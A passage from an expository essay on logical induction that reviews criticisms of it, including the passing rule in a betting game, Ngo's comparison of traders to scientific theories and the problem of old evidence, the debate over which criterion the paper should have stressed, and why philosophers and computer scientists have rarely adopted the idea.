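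The mistake seems to be in the rules about passing. Players may pass for as long as they like so that they have time to calculate, but this lets an opponent with a losing position pass forever and never pay. The trader in the proof keeps buying tickets on a true sentence but may never collect on them. The theorem would still fail if the rule about passing were changed, because the argument about λ applies to any computable market.

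The game is still a useful account of what someone is betting on when she bets on an unprovable conjecture, since it doesn't mention any axioms. The market is also easier to run because traders submit a separate order for each sentence. The price of a sentence is the point where buying and selling balance, so the algorithm doesn't need Brouwer's theorem. But a trader who thinks two sentences are either both true or both false has to estimate the price of one while bidding on the other.

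### A replacement for Bayesianism?

Much of the discussion of logical induction has taken place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two connected websites with many readers who work on AI safety. People there often call it Garrabrant induction, as Xu does in *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction*, a summary for readers without much mathematical training.

Ngo (2024), an AI researcher, listed logical induction among the alternatives to Bayesianism in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*. He complained in passing that it still assigns credences to statements that are simply true or false, whereas he would prefer to give degrees of truth to whole models of the world. He withdrew the complaint in a later post, *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, because the traders in logical induction now seemed to him like models, and their wealth like a degree of truth.

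He compared traders to scientific theories for several reasons. A trader can specialise in one subject and ignore the rest, just as a theory of heredity makes no predictions about comets, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything that might be observed. Two traders can both be right, but Bayesian hypotheses exclude each other. New traders also keep joining the market, while a standard Bayesian has to list every hypothesis at the start.

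Ngo admits that the comparison is incomplete, and one of the gaps is the problem of old evidence. Traders earn money only from bets that are still open. In a version of the market that took bets on astronomy, a trader that joined in 1915 and used Einstein's theory could profit from the bending of starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919, but not from Mercury's orbit, which everyone already knew about. Garber wanted to explain why Mercury's orbit should count in the theory's favour, but on this account it doesn't.

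Ngo thinks old evidence should count, but less than a successful prediction, because a theorist may have designed the theory to fit that evidence. He suggests that traders might learn to discount old evidence themselves if they knew enough about one another. But it isn't clear how to give a new trader credit for the past, since its bets would have changed the earlier prices. One might have to rerun the whole market.

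Wealth is also an awkward measure of truth, for two reasons that Ngo himself raises. If a good theory's wealth were split equally among ten slightly different versions of it, each version would have a tenth of the wealth but be about as true as the original. And some traders have no view of the world, such as one that just buys "A or B" whenever it is cheaper than A.

A reply to his post makes a more technical objection. The algorithm works with any computable list of traders and any suitable way of dividing the initial budgets among them, so a trader's wealth may reflect little more than its initial budget. In the earlier example, the price was 35 cents largely because the pessimist had more money. The same reply points out that a logical inductor keeps simulating traders that have lost their money. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's auction does ignore hypotheses that can't pay, so Ngo's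 idea may suit their theory better.

The objection isn't fatal, because a Bayesian's starting probabilities are arbitrary in a similar way. But a Bayesian can say exactly how much each observation should change those probabilities. Ngo would need a comparable rule that relates a trader's profits to how close its model is to the truth.

### Did the paper stress the wrong criterion?

The logical induction criterion judges a sequence of credences against one particular deductive process. A commenter on Xu's guide called this a mistake and said the paper should have emphasised methods that meet the criterion whatever deductive process supplies the theorems. Otherwise, the commenter argued, someone who knew in advance which theorems would appear could design credences around them and meet the criterion through foreknowledge instead of learning.

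The discussion began with the strange result that a reasoner would fail the logical induction criterion if it somehow adopted the credences a logical inductor converges to on the first day and never changed them.

Roughly, a trader could exploit the reasoner by going through a list of coin tosses that the axioms don't constrain. At each toss, the trader adds whichever outcome the reasoner finds less likely, and buys a ticket that pays $1 if the whole sequence so far occurs. The first ticket costs at most 50 cents, the second at most 25, and so on, so the tickets cost at most $1 altogether. No theorem ever rules the sequence out, so the trader's possible winnings grow without limit. This fails against a real logical inductor, because its credences are computable. The sequence would then be computable too, and the inductor would learn to expect it.

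The commenter found this result puzzling but not damning, and recalled unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that allows constant credences. Apparently, any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. If so, the choice between the two criteria matters much less if we require a method that works for all of them.

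This criticism applies more to the paper's presentation than to its result, since the 2016 algorithm accepts any deductive process as input and so already meets the stronger demand. Another commenter thought the guide should have mentioned defensive forecasting as a forerunner. In that technique, a forecaster chooses each probability so that a given betting strategy can't profit from it, much as the algorithm chooses prices at which its combined trader has nothing to buy or sell.

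### Why hasn't it spread further?

Pettigrew, Skipper and Bjerring, and Elga and Rayo don't explain why they omit logical induction, so any reason we give is conjecture. The preprint's length may have deterred some readers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the 15-page version appeared three years before Pettigrew's paper.

The venue may also have mattered, since philosophers mostly publish in journals, and *Logical Induction* was a preprint followed by a conference paper. However, these philosophers do read outside their field. Skipper and Bjerring cite Levesque's paper from a 1984 conference on artificial intelligence, and Pettigrew relies on a theorem from an engineering journal.

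A more convincing explanation is that they were asking a different question. Pettigrew's norms apply to a person's credences today and her plans for revising them, whereas the logical induction criterion constrains those credences only in the long run, so someone could know *Logical Induction* well and still have no reason to cite it in a paper like his.

Logical inductors may also appeal less to philosophers because it is hard to see why their credences change. When Pettigrew's student becomes more confident in Peirce's law, she can point to the truth-table row she has just completed. A logical inductor's credence might rise because thousands of simulated traders changed their orders, and nothing in the algorithm picks out one of these changes as the reason.

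Computer scientists have a different reason to avoid logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees come with poor bounds on how long they take to hold, so engineers could use little of it. Oesterheld and his co-authors, and later Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, adopted the idea of a market of competing programs and built new markets.
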